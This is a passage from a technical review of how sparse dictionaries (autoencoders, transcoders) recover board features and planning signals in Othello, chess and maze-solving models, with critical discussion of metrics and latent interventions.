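Many latents had no clear meaning when the researchers looked at the boards that activated each one most. One was easier to describe because, in 90% of the positions where it was active, the next move fell in the same small area at the bottom of the board. The researchers thought good strategy might make such moves predictable, but in random games the next move can be that predictable only if nearly all the legal moves lie in that area.

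In a more systematic count from early 2024, which Cao and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. The test used a newly trained eight-layer Othello model. Linear probes at layer 6 looked for three states ("empty", "own" and "opponent's") on each of the 64 squares, which makes 192 features. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 except the 12 for the four centre squares, which left 180 features. A feature counted as found if some autoencoder latent also had an AUROC above 0.9 for it. The autoencoder had 1,024 latents, of which about 122 were active on an average position.

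All nine features found were for empty squares, the easiest board state to detect. Outside the centre, a square is empty until its token appears in the game record, so a latent only has to detect whether that token has occurred. No latent passed the test for disc ownership, which can change many times in a game. The best one reached 0.86 on a corner square, where a disc can never change colour.

Ten more autoencoders with different random seeds gave a similar pattern. They mostly matched squares near the centre and in the corners, and only corner squares ever had a latent above 0.9 for the disc's owner.

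Some latents that failed the test still had a clear meaning. One was strongly active when squares F2 to F6 all held white discs, and less active when squares E2 to E6 did. Such a latent identifies five discs at once when it is on, but it is off too often to detect any one of them reliably.

The experiment had several weaknesses:

- The model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for Li and colleagues' model. It had learned from 640,000 games instead of 20 million.
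- The probes were wrong on 10% of squares, whereas probes on better models are wrong on less than 1%.
- The autoencoder learned from only 100,000 games, and another researcher suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data.
- The encoder and decoder shared one set of weights, so each latent had to use the same direction for detecting a pattern and for rebuilding the activation.

Using separate weights and earlier layers raised the count from 9 to 33. Replacing the L1 penalty, for instance with a variant of TopK, also gave significantly better results in the same set-up. A better Othello model alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Another group trained dictionaries of various sizes on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' model and informally reported extremely similar results.

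*Dictionary learning improves patch-free circuit discovery in mechanistic interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries to trace circuits in an Othello model. These circuits are the routes by which earlier latents contribute to later ones and to the predicted move. He, Ge and colleagues found latents for each kind of property that earlier researchers had probed for. This is weaker evidence of recovery than a count of the properties found, because a dictionary can contain examples of every kind and still miss most of the squares.

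### Over 500 dictionaries for each game

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale later in 2024. For each game, they trained over 500 autoencoders on the residual stream after the sixth layer, each on 300 million tokens. They scored the autoencoders by coverage, which measures how well the best single latent matches each feature, and by board reconstruction, which measures how well the board can be recovered from many precise latents combined.

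| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best chess dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, chess | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best Othello dictionaries | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, Othello | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are far above those for models with random weights, which were at most 0.08. Someone with the best Othello dictionary could work out nearly the whole board from the active latents and their labels, but would often need several latents to tell what was on one square.

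These are the best scores from hundreds of dictionaries, and the best coverage and the best reconstruction may come from different ones. The chess figures are also somewhat uncertain, because in a separate comparison with strategic properties the paper lists the best scores for piece positions as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85.

One of the chess latents shows how the way a model represents the board affects which board properties its latents match. It was active when there was a knight on e2 and Black was to move, and also when there was a knight on e7 and White was to move. The researchers think it detects an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back row, which is e2 for a White knight and e7 for a Black one.

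### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a new training method called p-annealing. An ideal sparsity penalty would count the active latents. A count doesn't change smoothly, though, so ordinary training can't minimise it, and the usual L1 penalty adds up the strengths instead. p-annealing starts with the L1 penalty and gradually moves towards a count:

penalty = λ(f₁^p + f₂^p + … + f_M^p)

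When p = 1, this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every active latent contributes about 1 regardless of its strength, so the sum approaches the number of active latents.

Suppose an autoencoder could represent something with two latents at strength 1 or with one latent at strength 2. The L1 penalty is 2λ either way. At p = 0.2, the penalty is still 2λ for the two latents but only 2^0.2λ ≈ 1.15λ for the single one, so training favours the single latent. A low p also reduces shrinkage, the tendency to understate a latent's strength, because raising the strength from 1 to 2 adds only 0.15λ to the penalty at p = 0.2, compared with λ under L1.

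Training that starts with a low p tends to get stuck in poor solutions. One likely reason is that a low p penalizes weak latents heavily. At a strength of 0.01, the pressure towards zero is about eight times as large at p = 0.2 as at p = 1, so a latent could disappear before it becomes useful. Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then lowered it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training.

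They also had to adjust λ, because changing p changes the size of the penalty. A latent with a strength of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum at p = 1 but about 0.40 at p = 0.2. After each change in p, they rescaled λ using the activations from recent batches:

new λ = old λ × (sum of f^old p) / (sum of f^new p)

This keeps the total penalty about the same from step to step but changes how it is divided between weak and strong latents.

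p-annealing improved the coverage of standard ReLU autoencoders in both games, to about the level of Gated ones. Gated autoencoders need about 50% more computation each time they process an activation, so p-annealing gave similar coverage at a lower cost. It wasn't better on every measure, since Gated autoencoders recovered more of the chess model's loss.

Both methods also reduced shrinkage, leaving reconstructions typically about 2% too weak in chess and about 20% too weak in Othello. The Othello dictionaries still had better board reconstruction, which is possible because board reconstruction depends on which latents are on, and a latent can be too weak and still be on in the right positions.

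### What larger dictionaries changed

Dictionaries with 8,192 latents had better board scores than those with 4,096, perhaps because they separated the board into more useful parts. Some of the gain in coverage could also come from having more latents to choose the best match from. Scoring random subsets of 4,096 latents from the larger dictionaries would help show how much this matters.

Both board scores were highest at moderate sparsity, around the point where activating more latents no longer improves loss recovered by much. The researchers also found latents from dictionaries at this sparsity the easiest to interpret by hand.

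### Strategic properties in chess

Karvonen and colleagues tested the chess dictionaries on properties that matter for choosing a move. The table gives F1 scores for the linear probe, the best single latent, the best latent from a model with random weights, and the high-precision latents together.

| Property | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, random weights | Latents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
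| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
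| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The latent for en passant is one of the most convincing matches. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside the player's own pawn. Detecting it requires information about both pawns, and the model with random weights had almost no success. The perfect score for check may only reflect the plus sign that marks check in the game record.

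The score of 0.96 for having a queen is much less impressive because the random model reached 0.93, perhaps by tracking the move number. The same applies to the score for having both bishops.

The low scores for forks and pins are weak evidence about the dictionaries, because even the probes detected these properties poorly. The dictionaries failed more clearly on "can give check". A probe detected this property with an F1 of 0.93, but the best latent scored hardly higher than one from the random model. The random model's score may only reflect how common the property is, since a latent that was always on would score 0.52 if White could give check in 35% of the positions.

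By contrast, the best single latents for threatened squares averaged 0.71, but the precise latents together reached 0.93, close to the probe's 0.96. The dictionary contained almost all of the information about which squares were threatened, divided among several latents per square.

### How dictionaries change from layer to layer

Most of these results come from one layer, but Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained dictionaries on all eight layers of an Othello model. For each of ten random seeds, they selected the 50 latents that best detected the state of a square, keeping only those with an AUROC above 0.7. In the first layer, these latents mostly detected the state of corner and edge squares, while in layers 2 and 4 they also detected the state of squares near the centre, where discs change colour more often.

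An AUROC of 0.7 is a low threshold, since a latent at that level still ranks a random pair of positions wrongly about 30% of the time. The maps therefore show where the dictionaries contain some information about the board, but not that each square has its own detector.

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which can't change colour for the rest of the game. Some had an AUROC above 0.8, mostly in layers 2 to 4. The highest scores, about 0.95, were for corners. But a corner disc is always stable, so detecting a stable corner disc is the same as detecting an occupied corner. One of these latents scored 0.95 on its corner and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88 on the next three squares along the edge, as one would expect if it mainly detected the corner.

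Another latent passed the 0.8 mark on 26 squares. Because stable discs accumulate during a game, a latent that tracked the number of moves could do the same. The labels are also flawed because they count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the colours. If Black holds the corner and White the square beside it, Black can still trap the white disc from the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that results varied between seeds and that the latents may represent simpler arrangements of corners and edges.

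Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a six-layer model trained on random games of Othello on a smaller, 6×6 board. For each layer, Zhang trained two sparse dictionaries, a transcoder and an autoencoder, both of the JumpReLU type with 8,192 latents. Training minimised the Othello model's own prediction loss with the dictionary in place, plus a penalty on the number of active latents, and didn't reward accurate reconstruction of the activations. With a dictionary in place, between 99.3% and 99.6% of the model's top predictions were legal moves, compared with 99.6% for the original model.

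Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each latent, using about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game to predict when the latent was on. The table shows the share of latents whose trees passed two F1 cut-offs.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
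| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Nearly perfect rules become rarer with depth, but the decline is less pronounced at the looser cut-off. Above 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 4 and then rises again, and the autoencoder's share is higher in layer 5 than in layer 1. The number of autoencoder latents above 0.99 was also higher in the last layer (280) than in the first (221), even though their share was lower, because far more latents were in use in the last layer.

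The first-layer figure of 58.1% is a share of only 258 of the 543 latents in use, because Zhang left out latents that were on too rarely to fit a tree. If none of the others followed a simple rule, the share of all 543 would be 28%. Many first-layer rules also describe the input directly. One latent, for example, was on until a move had been played on either of two particular squares. Such a latent is easy to understand, but it isn't evidence that the model has computed the state of the board.

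Some latents match board features. One in the fifth layer was active when the opponent had a disc on a particular square, with an F1 of 0.96. Unlike coverage, however, Zhang's test doesn't show whether most squares have a latent that indicates who owns them.

To find out why some latents were hard to explain, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 decision trees. About 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of autoencoder latents scored 0.90 or lower with both methods. Zhang concludes that the list of 700 properties lacked the right concepts. That may be true, but latents with no simple meaning would produce the same result.

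Zhang also argues that the unexplained latents reflect the Othello model itself, not poor training of the dictionaries, because the dictionaries preserved the model's predictions so well. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the dictionaries' training rewarded correct predictions, and a dictionary could have preserved the moves through a different computation from the original model's.

Six interventions suggest that at least some latents affect the predictions as their rules imply. In one, Zhang swapped the values of two first-layer latents that identified the latest move, so that the model received the signal for a move on square 18 instead of 32. The probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, switching off nine latents for an opponent's disc raised the probability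 of a move that the disc made illegal from 0.02% to 7.4%. All six interventions used the same game, so they don't show how reliably this works in other games.

### Eight designs and the detection of illegal moves

Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight designs that Cao and colleagues compared, so having thousands of latents doesn't guarantee a score near 0.95.

They also tested whether the dictionaries could help detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and left the rest unchanged. At each move they measured the step length, the distance between the model's current activation and the previous one, and compared it with the usual step length at that stage of legal games. Steps tended to be shorter than usual after an illegal move, so their detector compared the four steps starting at the suspect move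 with the four before it.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 when it measured the steps in the latents of a Gated autoencoder, the best of the eight designs. The other designs gave smaller improvements or none. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the detector still missed most of the available information.

The improvement from 0.68 to 0.75 may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best design using the same 500 games they used to compute the score. It is also evidence that the latents are useful together, but not that the autoencoder recovered individual features. The step length combines the changes in all 8,192 latents, and the test didn't identify any latent that represented an illegal move.

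Cao and colleagues found that one of the four possible openings accounts for only 10.8% of the games they used, instead of 25%. The games came from a file that Karvonen and colleagues had released cut off at 45 megabytes. Individual squares that should be equivalent by symmetry can therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to the model.

### From "9 of 180" to 0.95

The two best-known Othello results differ in almost every respect.

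| | Early 2024 count | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal predictions by the model | 5% | 0.01% |
| Activations for training the autoencoder | 5.2 million, used four times | 300 million |
| Latents | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
| Training method | L1 penalty, shared weights | Four methods, separate weights |
| Features | 180, including empty squares | 128, without empty squares |
| Criterion | One latent with AUROC above 0.9 | Best latent's F1, or precise latents together |
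| Result | 9 features, later 33 | Coverage 0.52, reconstruction 0.95 |

The difference is probably due only in small part to the model, given the informal report of similar results on Li and colleagues' model. Training clearly mattered, since separate weights and earlier layers alone raised the count from 9 to 33.

The change of measure may matter most. Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries score 0.95 when latents can be used together, but 0.52 when each feature needs its own latent, and a model with random weights scores 0.27 on that second measure. The early count also required a single latent for each feature, so 0.52 is the closer comparison, although it is an average F1 and the early result is a count of features above a cut-off. The list of features also changed. Karvonen and colleagues don't score empty squares, so the nine original matches would have added nothing to either score.

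Conversely, the early dictionary might have done better on board reconstruction than its nine matches suggest. Latents like the one for five white discs in a row fail an AUROC test on every square, but several together can reconstruct much of a board. Scoring that dictionary by board reconstruction would show how much of the progress since then came from better dictionaries rather than a more forgiving test.

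## Chess engines and maze solvers: testing whether the model uses a recovered feature

Interventions along probe directions gave good evidence that the Othello and chess models use their representations of the board. Researchers can test a latent in the same way, by changing its value while the model runs. Zhang did this with Othello latents in a single game. Studies of maze solvers and chess engines have tried it on more examples, and on features harder to compute than the position of a disc.

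### How to change a latent

Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction, f the strength of one latent and d the latent's direction. To set the strength to a new value f_new, a researcher can edit either the reconstruction or the original activation:

substitution: x_new = x̂ + (f_new − f) × d

addition: x_new = x + (f_new − f) × d

In the worked example near the start of this report, x was (2.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4), x̂ was (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4), and latent A had a strength of 2.0 and the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). Switching A off by substitution gives (0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4). Switching it off by addition gives (0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4).

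Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which by itself could change the model's behaviour. The right comparison is therefore a run that uses the unedited reconstruction. Adding the edit to the original activation keeps what the autoencoder missed, so the original run is a fair comparison.

Either method also needs a second comparison, with edits of similar size to other latents, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. This comparison matters less the more specific the prediction is. An arbitrary edit is more likely to change a chess move than to send a maze path through the particular gap that researchers predicted.

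Games and mazes allow a third comparison that is rarely possible with text. A researcher can switch off the latent for a pawn, separately run the unmodified model with the pawn taken off the board, and check whether the two results agree.

### Mazes as text

Spies and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes on a grid of up to 7 × 7 cells. Each cell has its own token. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, each written as four tokens (one cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon). It then gives the start and the target, and the model has to continue with the cells on the shortest path. The training mazes contained no loops, so each had only one solution.

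The researchers studied the best model of each of two types and nicknamed the models Stan and Terry. Both have six layers, activations of 512 numbers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The models differ mainly in how they represent token order. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation.

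For each model, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after the first layer. On average, 21 latents were active per token in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the activations with unaltered reconstructions left the models' average error the same to three digits, so reconstruction error is unlikely to explain the intervention results.

The decision trees described earlier found one latent for each connection in Terry, and a specific latent plus a shared one in Stan. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same arrangement, so it wasn't an accident of one training run.

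Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan's shared latent reflects information about token positions that the model did not separate from information about the maze. If so, this could explain why earlier attempts to steer maze models with linear probes failed. A probe finds a single direction for each connection, and moving Stan's activation along that direction would also change the shared part.

### What the attention heads write

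The researchers could check the latents without the autoencoder by looking at the first layer's attention heads. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection just listed.

If the grid's cells were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads would mostly copy information from cells of one colour, and the other two mostly from cells of the other colour. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection has one cell of each colour, and together the heads can collect information from both.

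A head's weights determine the vector it would add to the semicolon for any given connection. Spies and colleagues compared these vectors with the directions of the latents. In Stan, they agreed closely, but only after the researchers combined each specific latent with −0.6 times the shared one. They chose −0.6 because it gave the best agreement, which somewhat inflates the match, but a single number fitted to dozens of connections can't account for all of it.

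They also tested directly whether the heads affect the latents. At a semicolon after a given connection, they replaced one head's output with its average over examples without that connection, using 500 examples, and measured the change in the connection's latent. In Stan, the latents depended on the same heads identified from the weights, with the same division of the grid. In Terry, the heads also affected the latents, but without a clear pattern. Terry's latents are simpler than Stan's even though the mechanism that produces them is more complicated, so a clean match with a known feature doesn't imply that the computation behind it is equally simple.

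### Adding and removing connections

To add a connection to a maze, the researchers set its latent to the highest value they had observed for it, and to remove one, they set the latent to zero. They made the change at every semicolon in the list, tested 200 examples per connection, and counted an intervention as successful if the model then acted as if the maze had changed. In one example, they switched on Terry's latent 250, which stands for a connection between two neighbouring cells near the top of the grid. The model then gave a path through the new connection instead of the usual path it gave with the unaltered reconstruction.

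Spies and colleagues don't report a comparison with unrelated latents. This matters less than it would in other studies, because a random disturbance would seldom produce a valid path through the one connection the researchers chose.

Switching latents on worked better than switching them off. The researchers suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. There are other possible explanations:

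- Every removal failed in Stan, but for an unrelated reason. The removal test used mazes that contained an extra connection, and these lists were longer than any in Stan's training data. Stan couldn't solve such mazes even without an intervention, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes only from Terry.
- The two edits differ in size. Switching a latent on sets it to its maximum at every semicolon, of which a complete 6 × 6 maze has 35. Switching it off changes almost nothing except at the one semicolon where it was active.
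- The tokens for the two cells are still in the input after a removal. Later layers might read the connection from them directly, without using the semicolon.

The strength of the edit also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers set every added latent to 10, and the interventions mostly became less effective. For one connection whose activations they report, the maximum was 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 would be far too high for Terry and slightly low for Stan. A failed intervention may therefore have used the right latent at the wrong strength.

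Adding connections by changing the latents worked in only 35% of cases in Stan, but Stan failed when it received the same enlarged mazes as text. The later layers can apparently handle more connections than the model can read from its input. Stan's difficulty with longer mazes seems to come at least partly from how it represents token positions, and the researchers could find this out only by changing the latents.

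### A chess engine that receives the board

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied BT4, a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. BT4 has 15 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. It normally guides a search through possible moves, but it also plays well without one. In a single pass it solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one move and 70.7% of those with a mate in five, and it beat a player rated above 2100 in all five of their games.

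BT4 receives the board as input, with one token per square, whereas the models in the previous section receive a sequence of moves. This makes the pieces easy to find, so tactics are a harder test.

Lin and colleagues replaced both parts of every layer with sparse versions. For the MLPs they used TopK transcoders. For attention they used Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, which approximates the attention part with thousands of very simple heads. An ordinary attention head carries a whole vector from one square to another, while a Lorsa unit carries a single number. Its activation at square i is

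z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

Here x_j is the activation at square j, w is a learned vector that turns it into one number, and A_ij is the attention from square i to square j. The unit then adds z_i times its own fixed direction to the output, as a latent does. Because z_i is a sum over squares, a researcher can see how much each square contributed. If a unit is active on h7 and most of the sum comes from a bishop on d3, the unit is probably related to that bishop's control of h7.

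Each layer has 16,384 transcoder latents and 16,384 Lorsa units, with 30 of each active per square. These copies of the original layers are far from perfect. Explained variance is above 0.6 in every layer, but the Lorsa units do noticeably worse in the middle layers. Interventions by addition leave the original layers in place, which avoids some of the problems these errors could cause.

### Checking tactics with rules

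To test their interpretations, the researchers wrote a rule for each of a selection of latents and units, and measured how well it predicted the squares where the latent was active. They counted a latent as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. Some of the results were:

| Interpretation | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing knight | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
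| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | Transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | Lorsa | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Possible exchange of queens | Transcoder | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | Transcoder | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | Transcoder | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opposing queen threatens mate in one | Transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |

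The results get worse as the features get harder to compute. The first-layer latent for an opposing knight is perfect, as expected of a copy of the input. The latent for a mate threat is wrong a third of the time it fires and misses nine threats out of ten, which gives an F1 of 0.17. It might detect only one kind of threat, in which case the rule is too broad. Lin and colleagues prefer this explanation, which they call feature splitting, for the low recall of several latents. They also point out that weak activations on irrelevant squares lower the measured precision.

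These figures can't be used to estimate how many tactical features the dictionaries recovered. The researchers describe their list as "non-exhaustive", and it contains 21 latents and units out of about 490,000. They started from latents they could interpret and wrote rules to fit them, rather than listing tactics and searching for a latent that detects each one. The table would look the same even if dozens of basic tactics had no latent that detects them.

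Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the consistency of each latent's activations from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The players rated Lorsa units without seeing which squares had contributed to their activation, so the units may be easier to interpret in practice than their score suggests. The study has no random-weights control, and latents from untrained language models can also look consistent if they respond to something simple. The players gave the transcoder latents only 2.25 out of 5 for complexity, so many of those latents were probably simple.

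Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, chose their latents more neutrally. Their transformer also has one token per square, and they used this design for a version of Leela and for Maia-3, a model that predicts human moves. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 8,192 latents on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3, then described the first 20 latents in each layer. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, these 20 are close to a random sample.

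Many of the descriptions are specific, such as "enemy knight pinned by the active player's bishop" or a square from which the player's knight can give check. At least six of the 40 latents are marked as not interpretable, and others have mixed descriptions, such as one that activates on either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn. These results suggest that interpretable latents are common in such a model, not just among the examples researchers choose to publish. But Monroe and colleagues based their descriptions on the strongest activations and didn't measure precision or recall. They also didn't change any latents to see whether the model's moves changed, and they call their interpretability results preliminary.

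### One checkmate, three interventions

Lin and colleagues did change latents. They multiplied a latent's contribution to the residual stream by a factor α and added the result:

x_new = x + α × f × d

With α = −1 this switches the latent off. With α = −2 it reverses its contribution.

Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. Black's king can't take the queen on h7 because White's bishop on d3 protects it, and Black's rook on f7 can't take it because Black's knight on g7 is in the way.

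The researchers found three Lorsa units, in different layers, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they blocked the attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the probability of the mate fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they reversed the units' contributions with α = −2, it fell to 0.7%. The first result is the better guide to how much the model normally relies on these units, because blocking attention only removes information. Reversing a contribution can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself.

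A second intervention used a Lorsa unit that is active on squares in the same row that an opposing rook protects. In this position it was active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 should make the model treat the pawn there as protected and lower the probability of the mate. The probability fell to 9.32%, and several later latents related to an attack by the queen also switched off on h7. This result is convincing because the researchers used a latent that the network had to compute, and the change went in the direction expected from chess logic.

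The third and most surprising intervention involved White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate. The researchers switched off the latent for White's own pawns on that square and compared the result with the same position after taking the pawn off the board.

| Move | Original position | Pawn latent off | Pawn removed from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7, checkmate | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
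| Pawn takes on g7 | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Switching off the latent had almost the same effect on all three moves as changing the board. A general disturbance to the model would not easily explain this match. But the match is unsurprising, because the latent is in the first layer and nearly copies the input. The experiment confirms that the latent represents the pawn in the model's calculations, but it doesn't explain why the pawn matters so much.

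Lin and colleagues argue that with the pawn in place, BT4 evaluates White's queen as protected and favors a safe continuation. As evidence, they note that switching off the pawn latent reduces a later latent for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they changed that later latent directly, with α = −2, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 points for the pawn. The probability of Qxd7 also rose, by 2.0 points, although removing the pawn had almost eliminated that move. The queen-exchange latent can therefore account for at most a small part of the effect.

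An effect this small, a shift of a few points in a move's probability, could be in the expected direction by chance. When the researchers varied randomly chosen active latents in 100 positions, about as many raised the probability of the model's preferred move as lowered it.

The researchers also measured effects across many positions. For each of the two most likely moves, they ranked the latents by how much switching them off changed the move's probability, and kept the top 100. About 13 of the 100 were the same for both moves, so 7% of all the latents in either set were in both. When the model strongly preferred one move, only about three were the same. BT4 thus seems to evaluate different moves largely with different latents. In the later layers, the influential latents increasingly sat on the squares where the move starts and ends. This is almost inevitable in the last layer, because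 BT4 calculates each move's probability from those two squares.

### Steering a model that imitates weaker players

Maia-2 predicts which move a human would play, given the position and both players' ratings. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model plays worse at low ratings because it represents the position less well or because it uses the same information differently. The experiment is also the largest test of whether a chess model uses its latents.

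Maia-2 processes the board with a convolutional network, followed by two transformer layers. Jiao and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the output of each layer's MLP. To choose among the resulting dictionaries, they found each dictionary's best latent for each of 93 labelled concepts, scored it by AUROC, and kept the dictionary with the highest total. The concepts were 64 piece locations and 29 properties such as checks and open files. The chosen dictionaries had 16,384 latents, the largest size they tried.

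The researchers chose the dictionary that did best on the reference list, so that list can no longer provide independent evidence of recovery. For the next step they used a separate list of 172 concepts, including threats to pieces on each square, forks, pins and dangers to the king. The two lists still partly overlap, as both contain open files and possible captures on important squares.

Linear probes detected the 172 concepts with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating, so the information was available even when the model was imitating a weak player. The researchers then selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. For 71 concepts, they found enough positions in which the blunder ignored the concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece where it was.

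For each of these concepts, they took up to 20 of the latents with the highest AUROC and multiplied their strengths by a factor of 2 to 20. They used training positions to choose the number of latents and the factor for each concept and rating, then measured the results on new positions. For comparison, they did the same with random latents. They also retrained only the model's final layer for each concept, using the best moves as labels.

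| | Best move found, ratings below 1200 | Blunders | Moves that ignore the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.4% | 52.5% | 93.7% |
| Random latents | 16.3% | 47.3% | 83.8% |
| Latents for the concept | 42.7% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Retrained final layer | 82.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

The last two columns cover all the ratings at which the unaltered model failed to find the best move.

Strengthening the latents for a concept nearly tripled the share of best moves at low ratings. Strengthening random latents produced about 7% of that gain and about a quarter of the reduction in blunders. The concept's latents closed 41% of the gap between the unaltered model and a model with a retrained layer, which serves as the upper benchmark here, as linear probes do in tests of recovery.

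The comparison with random latents may be too easy. Multiplying a latent that is off leaves it at zero, and most latents are off in any given position. If 1% of latents were active, a random set of 20 would contain an active one only 18% of the time, so in most positions the intervention would only replace the activation with its reconstruction. A fairer comparison would strengthen random latents that are active in the same position. An even stricter one would strengthen the latents for a different concept, to test whether the improvement is specific to the original concept. Jiao and colleagues did check this for the retrained layers. A layer trained for one concept generally did worse than the unaltered model on positions that involved another, except at the lowest ratings.

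The experiment also used only positions in which the model could already find the best move at a higher rating. It doesn't show that strengthening the latents would improve Maia-2's moves in ordinary positions, where doing so might make the model give a threat too much weight. Within these limits, it is good evidence that latents chosen only because they matched labelled concepts can influence the model's moves as the labels predict.

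The model played better moves after the intervention, but probes trained beforehand still detected the concepts, and their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### Latents for plans

All the features so far describe a single position. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for latents that represent the goal of a plan. The model was an older Leela network, which is convolutional rather than a transformer.

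A contrastive sparse autoencoder learns from pairs. Both examples in a pair start from the same position, but one also includes a later position from the best line of play, and the other a later position from a worse line. Poupart divided the latents into a common set c, meant for what the two examples share, and a differentiating set d, meant for what distinguishes them. An additional term in the loss enforces the division:

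contrastive loss = Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺ × d⁻

The plus sign marks the best line and the minus sign marks the worse one. The first sum is zero if every common latent has the same strength in both examples. The second sum is zero if no differentiating latent is active in both.

If the method works, it should be possible to predict whether an example comes from the best line using the differentiating latents, but not using the common ones. Poupart tested this with linear probes, which had an F1 of 0.566 on the differentiating latents and 0.537 on the common ones (these figures are from the paper's table; its text gives the opposite order). Random guessing would score 0.5 if half the examples came from the best line. The differentiating latents therefore contained very little information about which line was better, and hardly more than the common latents, which weren't supposed to contain any.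 Poupart also shows latents that seem related to the safety of pieces and to threats by a rook, but chose them by hand and didn't test them by intervention.

Lin and colleagues found a more direct sign of planning in BT4. In one position, the model correctly sacrifices a knight on g6 to force mate on the next move with a rook on h4. Several of the latents that influenced the knight move represent a rook attack and are active on h4, where nothing happens until a move later. The researchers selected latents by switching each one off and measuring the effect on the knight move, so the result is some evidence that the model uses the later rook attack to choose the sacrifice. So far the evidence comes from individual positions and doesn't include a count of how often such latents appear when a plan requires them.

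## Vision transformers: human labels in place of exact states

Nobody can list everything in a photograph the way a program can list every piece on a chessboard. Researchers test dictionaries for vision models by comparing latents with concepts that people have labelled, editing pictures so that only one thing changes, or using scores that need no labels.

### Patches, whole images and captions

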